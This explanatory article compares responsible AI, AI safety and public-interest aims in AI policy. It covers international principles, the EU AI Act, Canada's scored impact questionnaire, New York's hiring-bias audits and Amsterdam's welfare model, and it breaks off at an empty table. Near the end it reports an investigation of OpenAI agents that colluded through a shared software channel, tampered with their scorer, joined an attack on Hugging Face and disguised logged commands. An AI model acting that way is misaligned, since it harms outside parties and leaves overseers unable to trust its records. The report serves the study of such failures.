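# Responsible AI, AI safety and the public interest in national and international AI policy

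## The three aims and the tools of AI policy

AI policy is the laws, spending, standards and agreements that public authorities use to shape the effects of artificial intelligence. It has no agreed formal definition. The former Mexican foreign minister Luis Videgaray (2024) described it in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a lecture in Barbados, as getting the most benefit from AI while keeping the risks and costs low, and most governments would accept that aim.

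When governments explain what they want from AI policy, they usually say that AI should be responsible, be safe and serve the public. These three aims come from different people working on different problems, and they lead to different rules and institutions, although they appear together so often that they read like synonyms.

### Where the aims come from

Responsible AI is the aim that those who build or use AI respect rights, treat people fairly, explain decisions and answer for harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces its roots to the ethics of technology and the social study of science. Responsible AI became a field of its own from the mid-2010s, when organisations began to use AI systems in practice. Much of its content came from human-rights law, and data-protection law supplied existing duties for anyone who handles personal information. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca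 and Effy Vayena read 84 AI ethics documents from governments, companies and other bodies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they found that the documents converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, doing no harm, responsibility and privacy.

Some authors use "responsible AI" to cover all three aims. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which compares 135 countries and jurisdictions, defines it as AI that respects human rights, protects people from harm, promotes inclusion and serves the public good. This breadth becomes a problem when readers want to know whether a country with a high score has done anything about a specific risk, such as dangerous models.

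AI safety is the aim of preventing harm from AI systems that fail, are misused or escape human control. Its older root is engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, place it in the same tradition as work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet. The largest group of the 383 papers they reviewed deals with ordinary faults such as noisy data. Engineers in this tradition consider the whole system, including the people in it. On these grounds, Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that a reliable model isn't necessarily safe.

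The younger root is the worry that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Since 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, "safety" in policy has often meant protection from severe risks posed by frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The scientific report that grew out of that summit has also narrowed its focus. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and the environment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped those subjects to concentrate on frontier models, though its glossary still defines a safe system broadly, as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction.

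The public interest aim in AI policy is for the technology to benefit the public as a whole, through useful applications, wide access and a public say over it. This aim comes from development policy, above all the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015, and from the law and administration of public services, where judges and officials have long had to decide whether a measure serves the public or only particular people or groups. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) concede that the term has no shared definition. They write that many theorists think a community has to work out its interest issue by issue, through fair procedures, which makes the public interest harder to check than, for example, compliance with a privacy law.

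Programmes labelled "AI for good", which apply AI to health, education or climate, cover one part of this aim. Züger and her co-authors complain that the people who run such projects rarely explain what they mean by "good" and often don't measure whether they achieved it. Another part concerns ownership. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues for "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund, provide and govern.

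### A chatbot in a benefits office

In a hypothetical case, a ministry buys a chatbot to help people claim benefits. The supplier built it on a frontier model that another company trained abroad.

An official whose concern is responsible AI would want to know:

- Does the chatbot serve a claimant who writes in a second language as well as one who writes like a lawyer?
- Do people know that they are talking to a machine, and can they find out why it told them they don't qualify?
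- Where do their health and income details go?
- If bad advice costs a family a month's rent, who answers for it?

A colleague who worries about safety has other questions:

- How often does the chatbot invent a rule, and would anyone notice?
- Could a stranger trick it into revealing someone else's file?
- If it can submit forms or change records by itself, can staff stop it and undo what it did?
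- Could the model underneath help a user break into computers or make a weapon?

And someone who has the public interest in mind would ask:

- Do more people now get the money the law owes them?
- Would a shorter form, or twenty more staff, have done the job better for the same price?
- What happens to claimants with no phone?
- Did claimants have any say in this, and could the ministry leave the supplier in five years' time?

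A single fault can matter for all three aims. If the chatbot invents a rule, that is a malfunction, and it keeps money from people who need it. It is also unfair if it mostly affects migrants. Still, meeting one aim guarantees little about the others. The chatbot could be fair and well documented but useless, or popular but leak files.

Researchers split the work along a similar line. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Concerns such as the lack of a way to contest an automated decision appeared mostly in the ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers. Opaque systems and weak governance were concerns in both.

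A real ministry might ask none of these questions. In EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), the national audit offices of Israel and eleven European countries examined how ready their governments were for AI and found that the performance measures for government AI projects often concentrate on efficiency. By such a measure, the chatbot succeeds if it saves staff time, regardless of what it tells claimants.

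### The tools

Governments pursue all three aims with much the same set of tools.

| Tool | What it is | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Short statements of values that no one can enforce. With guidelines and declarations they make up "soft law" | The ministry promises "transparent" AI |
| Binding rules | Laws and orders that a court or regulator can enforce | A law obliges the ministry to tell claimants that they are talking to a machine |
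| Technical standards | Detailed specifications for how to build, test or document a system | The supplier records its tests in an agreed format |
| Impact assessments | Structured studies, made before a system is in use, of whom it may harm and how | Staff work out which claimants would lose most from bad advice |
| Audits | Checks of a system or organisation against a stated standard, by insiders or outsiders | An outside firm checks a sample of conversations against equality law |
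| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities | Government testers try to get the underlying model to help with a cyberattack |
| Public programmes | Public money, staff or infrastructure for AI that serves the public | The ministry pays for a version in minority languages |

The testers in the evaluation row would probably work for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them. Several countries have one, under various names.

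Scholars of public policy classify policy tools by the resource a government uses: information, legal authority, money or organisation. Azin and Zandhessami (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) also ranks tools on four levels, from measures that only enable good conduct to direct command by the state. Impact assessments appear on the first level as a voluntary template and on the third as a legal duty, so a tool's name is a poor guide to how binding it is.

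In Britain, for example, the National AI Strategy of 2021 sets priorities for ten years but, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes, creates no duties about how any particular AI system behaves. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Standard sounds more modest, but it has been mandatory across central government since 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public, so a British ministry using the benefits chatbot would normally have to publish a record of the tool's purpose, data, risks and human oversight.

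### Who makes the policy

National governments make most AI policy, since they pass laws, control budgets and buy AI systems such as chatbots. Azin and Zandhessami count more than 60 countries that had published national AI strategies by 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024. The European Union operates between the national and international levels, and its AI Act of 2024 is binding law in all member states.

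Most governments, like the invented ministry, have to govern models built by companies in the United States or China. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that these governments can neither license nor tax those companies. This is one reason they turn to international bodies, of which five matter most.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019, and 47 governments and other authorities now adhere to them. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The G7 group of large advanced economies aimed its Hiroshima Process of 2023 at the most advanced systems. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature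 in 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it. Countries outside Europe can join, though Schwab and colleagues note that no African state took part in the negotiations.

The United Nations itself has two newer bodies. According to a commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), an international scientific panel is to supply evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue gives member states a place to discuss how to govern it. Apart from the Council of Europe's treaty, none of this is enforceable, and neither are the declarations from the summits governments have held since Bletchley Park.

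### Four signs of rank

Governments seldom admit that they rank one aim above another. Outsiders have to infer the ranking from four signs: which aims come first in the policy text, which are backed by binding rules, which get money and staff, and which give way when aims conflict.

A policy's wording is the easiest evidence to check, but also the weakest. The OECD's list of principles opens with inclusive growth and well-being and puts safety fourth out of five, but the order doesn't necessarily reflect priority. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) take a more careful approach, with a tool that scores how strongly a policy text emphasises goals such as safety, civil rights or industrial strength. They say that it measures emphasis, not whether the policy works. Reading the text also can't detect insincerity. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial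 intelligence plans in 34 countries* allows for what it calls opportunistic signals, as when a government announces AI for public services but actually intends to use it for weapons.

Legal force is better evidence, because a legal duty takes effort to impose and to obey, but fewer policies have it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They looked at four areas of policy for general-purpose AI: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

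Some aims also become law more readily than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists four principles that moved from ethics documents into legislation: fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Doing no harm, the principle nearest to safety, isn't on that list. But lawmakers may be legislating for safety under another name, since the EU's AI Act has a separate tier of duties for models that carry systemic risk.

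The twelve audit offices call funding "a decisive test of seriousness", but the test is hard to apply because fewer than half of the countries could report a clearly defined AI budget. The others included AI spending in broader digital or sectoral budgets. Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Its six units include one for regulation and compliance, one for AI safety and one for "AI for Societal Good", which roughly correspond to the three aims. The number of staff in each unit would show much more about how the office ranks those aims than the total does.

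The clearest sign of a policy's priorities is which aim gives way when two conflict, because somebody had to choose. Suppose the safety tests on the benefits chatbot overrun and the ministry has promised a launch before winter, when heating claims peak. The ministry must either cut the tests short or make claimants wait. Choices like this mostly happen in meetings that leave no public record, but some are visible in advance. When a law exempts defence and security bodies from its rules, its drafters have already decided which aim gives way. Adeleke and colleagues record such exemptions for each framework they assess. An agency's powers are another clue. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample can act on what they find. If a body without that power discovers a danger the week before a launch, it can report the danger but can't stop the launch.

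These signs can conflict without anyone being dishonest, partly because some of them are old. Four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and much of the law now applied to chatbots was not written for them. Regardless of its ministers' current views, a country may have strict privacy duties and no binding safety tests because it passed a data-protection act years ago.

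The aims also call for different tools. Rights need laws, dangerous abilities need testing, and access to useful services needs funding. A count of statutes will therefore tend to put responsible AI first, while a comparison of budgets will tend to favor the public interest, though those budgets also include a lot of industrial policy. Azin and Zandhessami report a similar pattern in national strategies: economic goals in the more coherent ones come with solid funding, while ethical goals often lack matching rules. Their paper gives the sample only as "15-20" strategies, so this is weak evidence.

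## Responsible AI: principles, impact assessments and audits

Three international texts supply most of the vocabulary of responsible AI. All three include safety, but as one concern among several.

The earliest is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which member governments revised in 2024. Its five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law and human rights, including fairness and privacy; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Under the safety principle, a system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, without posing "unreasonable" risks. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves badly. It also put risk management under accountability, so the safety principle doesn't contain everything the OECD recommends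 for safety.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is longer and more ambitious. Safety and security is the second of its ten principles and takes up one short paragraph. Fairness gets much more space and includes public-interest matters, such as access to AI for rural areas and for speakers of different languages. A few provisions are quite specific, such as those saying that governments shouldn't use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that a human should make the final decision when lives are at stake.

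The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature is the only treaty of the three. Its principles are human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and "safe innovation", which is mostly about giving developers supervised places to test their systems. A later article contains the stronger safety provision. It obliges governments to ensure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed and reduced, to require testing before first use "where appropriate", and to consider banning some uses. National defence is outside the treaty, governments needn't apply it to national security, and most research on unreleased systems is exempt. A dangerous ability that a company discovers in a model before release would therefore often fall outside the treaty.

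The Council of Europe's AI convention isn't in force yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it had 21 signatures by September 2026, and in May the EU became the first to ratify it. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies under the treaty. Norway will apply its principles to them directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

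### Responsible, trustworthy and lawful

The OECD calls its principles a guide to "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The phrase makes a useful distinction between trustworthiness, which is a property of a system, and responsibility, which belongs to the people and organisations in charge of it. UNESCO likewise treats trustworthiness as the result of people applying the principles. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in British local government, reports that academics who write about the public sector tend to prefer the term "responsible", because the law can assign responsibility to an institution.

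Trustworthy systems and responsible organisations don't always go together. The benefits chatbot from the previous section might be accurate and secure, while nobody at the ministry has the job of handling complaints about it. The ministry would be acting more responsibly if it tested a bad chatbot thoroughly, found that it couldn't be trusted, and dropped it.

Legal compliance doesn't guarantee that AI is used responsibly. Councils in Britain carry out data-protection and equality assessments, but Lyu and colleagues point out that completing both doesn't mean meeting the highest ethical standard. Some laws on responsible AI require very little. An employer can comply with New York City's law on hiring software by publishing figures on the software's results, even if they show that it rejects most women. Other laws against discrimination would still apply.

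### Canada's scored questionnaire

Officials need something more specific than principles. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the directive. Departments must follow it, but it is an internal government rule, not a statute.

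Before a system goes live, the department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of about a hundred questions. Some answers add risk points, depending on whom the decisions affect, how long the effects last and what data the system uses. Others earn points for precautions, such as testing the data for bias or giving people a way to appeal. The tool expresses the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the precautions earn at least 80 percent of the points available for them, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. The final score puts the system on one of four levels.

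| Level | Score | Likely effect of the decisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, and brief | The software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | The software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

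Higher levels also bring stricter duties to explain decisions and to have experts review the system. The department must publish the assessment results.

Suppose a system scores 58 percent. That is Level III, so a person must make the final decision. If the department has earned enough points for precautions, the score falls to 49.3 percent (58 × 0.85), which is Level II, and the software may decide alone. The reduction is reasonable if the precautions work, but the questionnaire mostly records whether they exist, and the department that wants to use the system fills it out.

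Even so, unlike a list of principles, the Canadian approach forces officials to compare systems on one scale and attaches a consequence to the result. A department that thinks a tool is harmless has to give its reasons in a form that outsiders can later read and dispute.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit, policing, migration, the courts and public benefits, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. A chatbot that judges whether a claimant qualifies for benefits would count as high-risk, but one that only explains the form probably would not.

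Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before the system reaches the market, the provider must:

- identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them
- check the training data for gaps and bias
- write technical documentation and instructions for use
- make the system keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and stop it
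- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The provider then assesses whether the system meets these requirements, without an outside inspector for most uses on the list. After the sale, the provider has to keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

Several of these duties are ordinary safety engineering. Under the Act, a single procedure covers both responsible AI and product safety, so a provider would fail the assessment for skimping on robustness as well as for ignoring bias.

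The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system.

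For that assessment, a benefits office would describe how the system fits into its work, how long and how often it will be used, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. The office would then set out the specific harms those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would notify the national authority that supervises the market of the results, but wouldn't need the authority's approval.

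A provider may also conclude that its system isn't high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed area, because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exception makes sense for software that sorts incoming mail, but the provider makes the initial judgement and has an obvious interest in finding its system exempt. How much this matters in practice is unknown, because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

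### Public registers of algorithms

An assessment is of little use to someone who doesn't know the system exists, so some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use.

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, two years after Amsterdam started its own. The national register followed a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk model that took nationality into account. An entry typically gives the algorithm's purpose, the data it uses, its legal basis and the role of human staff. A parent could use this information to ask better questions, but the register doesn't explain individual decisions.

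The main weakness of AI registers is that public bodies leave systems out of them. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Only 5 percent of them appeared in the register. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems. Registration wasn't a legal duty at the time, and some of the systems were experiments, so the omissions aren't evidence of lawbreaking.

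In Colombia, researchers outside government did much of the scrutiny of public-sector algorithms. Juan David Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena (2023) mapped 113 automated decision systems in the Colombian public sector. Gutiérrez also asked a government agency for the source code of CoronApp, the state's pandemic app, and went to court when the agency refused. In 2025 the Constitutional Court held that the refusal had violated his right to public information. Unlike the Dutch register, the case gives Colombians a right that one person can enforce against an unwilling agency, but enforcing it took an academic familiar with the law several years.

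Few other countries have gone this far. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that fewer than one in five countries require public bodies to disclose their algorithmic systems.

### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make private companies audit AI. It covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

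The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that does best. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations, such as Black women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

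A ratio of 0.6 means that women are selected at 60 percent of the rate of men. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The tool in this example would have to select 32 women to reach 0.8. The New York law has no such threshold, and an employer may keep using a tool whatever its ratio.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers, since a lottery would score close to 1.0. It doesn't cover age or disability, and it omits people who saw the notice and never applied. It is unstable with small numbers. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8.

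Nor does it reveal the cause of a gap. Suppose that the 200 applicants in the example had applied for two different jobs:

| | Men applying | Men selected | Women applying | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Job B | 50 | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Both jobs | 100 | 40 | 100 | 24 |

The tool selects 60 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women for job A, and 20 percent of each for job B. The combined ratio is still 0.6, because most of the women applied for job B. Pooling can also hide real bias when a tool favours men for one job and women for another. This matters in New York because an auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool.

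So the ratio is a decent reason to look further. A woman who learns that a tool passes women at 60 percent of the rate for men has grounds to ask the employer why, but she will rarely learn this.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These low numbers may not mean that violations are widespread, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city defined this to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, or the most important one, or that it overrides other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the software slightly less weight than that, publish nothing, and never have to tell anyone how it reached this view. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether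 an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for all public audits available as of early November 2024 and found more, but still only 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98 percent of these companies used hiring software, according to an industry report. The law does not cover all of that software, and some of the companies may not use it to hire in New York, but such exceptions would have to be very common to explain a gap this large.

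The best evidence on enforcement comes from an audit by the New York State Comptroller. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller's office called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Among 32 companies, they found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

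The state's 17 cases are only "potential" violations, since its auditors also had to judge from outside. But they and the city reviewed the same companies, so the choice of sample can't explain the difference between 17 and 1. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. That is a serious flaw in a disclosure law, because the employers most likely to be breaking it were the hardest for the city to catch.

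New York City agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which the impact ratio does not measure.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

New York's employers mostly did the minimum or less. Amsterdam is a good test of what happens when a public body tries hard. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe its attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

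The city wanted a model, Smart Check, that would pick out welfare applications likely to contain errors or fraud, so that caseworkers could investigate only those. It chose a type of model that staff could inspect to see how it reached its results. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and the developers excluded nationality, gender and age. The city hired outside consultants to examine the model for bias and consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

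The city wanted the burden of wrongful investigation to fall evenly on different groups, but that is hard to define. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 20 faulty applications in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that catches 80 percent of the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones treats the groups equally by that measure. But it wrongly flags 8 of the 24 people it flags in the first group, or one in three, and 9 of the 17 in the second, or more than half. A flagged applicant from the second group is therefore much more likely to have done nothing wrong. When groups have different shares of faulty applications, no realistic model can be fair by both measures, so somebody has to choose between them.

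Smart Check's first version, which was trained on past investigations, wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. Leaving out nationality hadn't prevented this, since other information can stand in for it. To detect the problem, the city needed to know people's nationality, which raises a privacy concern. The developers gave some of the training cases more weight and others less, and the difference largely disappeared in their tests.

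The city then piloted the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. Bias returned in a different direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model also failed at its main task, because it would have led to more investigations than caseworkers started on their own and was no better than they were at finding the applications that deserved one. The city ended the project that November.

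The pilot shows that passing a bias test on old data is weak evidence that a model will treat new applicants fairly. Annual audits like New York's have the same weakness because they usually rely on historical data. However, one pilot of one model can't prove that fair welfare models are impossible, and the live sample was small enough that some of the new bias could be due to chance.

This can also fairly be counted as a success for responsible AI, because the city decided in advance what it would measure, measured it, and stopped. But the Participation Council had questioned whether the city should use a model to look for suspects among welfare applicants at all, a more basic objection that could not be resolved by testing for bias.

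### National policy in local councils

Most public bodies have less money and fewer specialists than Amsterdam had. Lyu and colleagues describe responsible AI in such bodies, drawing on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 17 people who make policy or work with AI in the British public sector. They paid special attention to services for children with special educational needs. National policy rests on five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). Local councils have to put these principles into practice, along with a series of national guides and playbooks.

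The researchers found five problems: staff using AI tools without permission, dependence on a few large suppliers, a lack of skills, no agreed way to measure results, and confusion over who is accountable. These problems tend to make one another worse. National guidance warns civil servants not to enter personal data into public chatbots, but interviewees described council staff pasting in sensitive case notes, often because their employer had offered no training or safe alternative. One interviewee said their council's AI policy was "buried somewhere" and full of jargon.

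A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. A colleague said that if the social worker hadn't noticed the error, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. The example supports the usual demand for human oversight, but it also shows that oversight can depend on one busy employee reading carefully.

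Some interviewees thought that a tool's bias is easier to monitor than a caseworker's, and several considered doing nothing to be the biggest risk. But interviewees complained that good practice is "only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". If that is right, the same national principles will do less to protect children in poorer councils than in well-staffed ones nearby.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the researchers call their findings illustrative. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may also be unusually worried about it. But the Dutch auditors found something similar when they counted systems across a whole central government, so it is less likely that the British interviewees were describing a few unusual councils.

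### Are the principles too vague?

A common objection to responsible AI is that its principles are too vague to constrain anyone. Much in the texts supports this, and a minister could sign them all without changing anything. The OECD asks for measures "appropriate to the context", and the Council of Europe's treaty repeatedly uses the phrase "as appropriate". UNESCO acknowledges that its principles can conflict and recommends settling each conflict case by case, within the limits of human rights law.

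Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, found no universal definition of responsible AI to hold companies to. They note that the OECD describes it with a string of adjectives, whereas Canada's government and Google each describe a process. They therefore compiled their own list of keywords and searched the technical reports that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had published about their models. The keywords made up 391 of roughly 98,000 words, and nearly half of those were forms of "safety". Neither "human rights" nor "public interest" appeared in the reports.

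Counting words is a crude method, since a company could treat people well without using those words, and a technical report is an odd place to look for discussion of human rights. On the websites of these three companies and a fourth, xAI, they also found nobody named as accountable for responsible AI, which is harder to dismiss.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made a better version of the objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that vague principles can work, but only if institutions support them. Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, and these constrain doctors because doctors share a duty to their patients, have long experience of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence. AI developers have little of this.

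Defenders reply that the principles were meant to be general. Governments that disagree about details, they say, can sign them and settle the details later in law. There is some evidence that this happens. The treaty's definition of an AI system is nearly identical to the OECD's, including the sentence about "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness", and the EU AI Act's is close. A shared definition helps lawyers in different countries talk about the same thing, but it doesn't restrict what anyone does. More importantly, some of the principles, such as fairness and privacy, have become law. The principles may be only part of the reason, though, because privacy and discrimination law are much older than the OECD's list.

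The New York law is a problem for both sides of this argument. Its central requirement is a simple formula, so it isn't vague, yet most employers seem to have published nothing. They could decide for themselves that the law didn't cover them, and the city rarely checked. The Canadian questionnaire and the EU's exception for narrow tasks also rely on organisations to judge their own systems. In these cases, who decides whether the rule applies and whether anyone checks that decision matter more than how exact the rule is. New York could fix much of this without changing the formula, by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to state publicly why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply to it.

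## AI safety: from reliable products to tests of frontier models

An employer in New York can decide for itself whether the bias-audit law covers its hiring software. Developers of the largest AI models have less discretion, because the safety laws that apply to them start from a measurable criterion, the computing power used to train the model. Policy texts use "safety" to mean three things, and these laws deal with only one of them.

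Product safety means a system works reliably and doesn't hurt people in ordinary use, as when a car's software brakes for a pedestrian in heavy rain. Security means the system resists attack and misuse. Frontier safety is about very capable models, which might help someone cause mass harm or might act outside their developer's control.

People who are good at one kind of AI safety can easily miss problems in another. Product engineers worry about system failures, while people in frontier safety often worry about the harm a model can do when it works, for example by giving a terrorist correct instructions for making a nerve agent. The OECD's safety principle covers both normal use and foreseeable misuse, so it mixes product safety and security. The scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit now concentrates on frontier models. A government can endorse both texts and call its policy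 "safe AI" without saying which kind of safety it will fund.

### A biased hiring tool and a break-in

Suppose an employer orders software that ranks applicants by how much they resemble its best-paid staff. Most of those staff are men, so the software favors men. It never crashes, nobody has tampered with it, and it couldn't help anyone build a weapon. If the employer's specification required equally qualified men and women to rank equally, the software is faulty, and ordinary product testing should catch this. If the specification didn't include this requirement, the problem lies in the design, which the software follows correctly.

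The EU AI Act avoids the question of whether a biased hiring tool is unsafe or unfair, since its single procedure for high-risk systems covers both kinds of fault. That is sensible for a provider, but calling the tool "unsafe" is less helpful to a government dividing work among its offices, because people who test whether models can help with weapons would not notice the tool's bias. Calling the tool unfair and treating it as a failure of responsible AI is clearer.

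The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download, is harder to classify. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. Afterwards it let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

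OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. It mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks, and these agents started looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other through a shared system for installing software, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they could produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got there. Although the scorer made no such check, hundreds of agents tried to fool it or tamper with it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scoring worked.

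According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. Some also found a way to make the record of their actions show one command while they ran another. The investigators found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The cases they saw were small trials, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases.

All three meanings of safety apply here. OpenAI's test was a defective product, with broken tasks. Its security failed, as did Hugging Face's. And capable models coordinated for days in a way their developer neither intended nor stopped, which is a small version of what people in frontier safety fear. The first problem suggests a need for better tasks, the second for stronger isolation, and the third for training that makes models unwilling to act this way, which most companies would find harder than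 the other two.

The investigation can't show which repair matters most. It didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI also chose the dates and could redact non-public information. The researchers had six days on the premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI models that they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but Wijk and colleagues admit that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting decisions. Shortly before this investigation began, METR had called for broader ones that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs, and it accepted that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

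### How frontier safety became law

The European Union and some American states, including California and New York, have adopted binding rules on frontier safety, and the large developers have written their own policies. The table shows the status of the main rules in early December 2026.

| Rules | Covers | Publish or report | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
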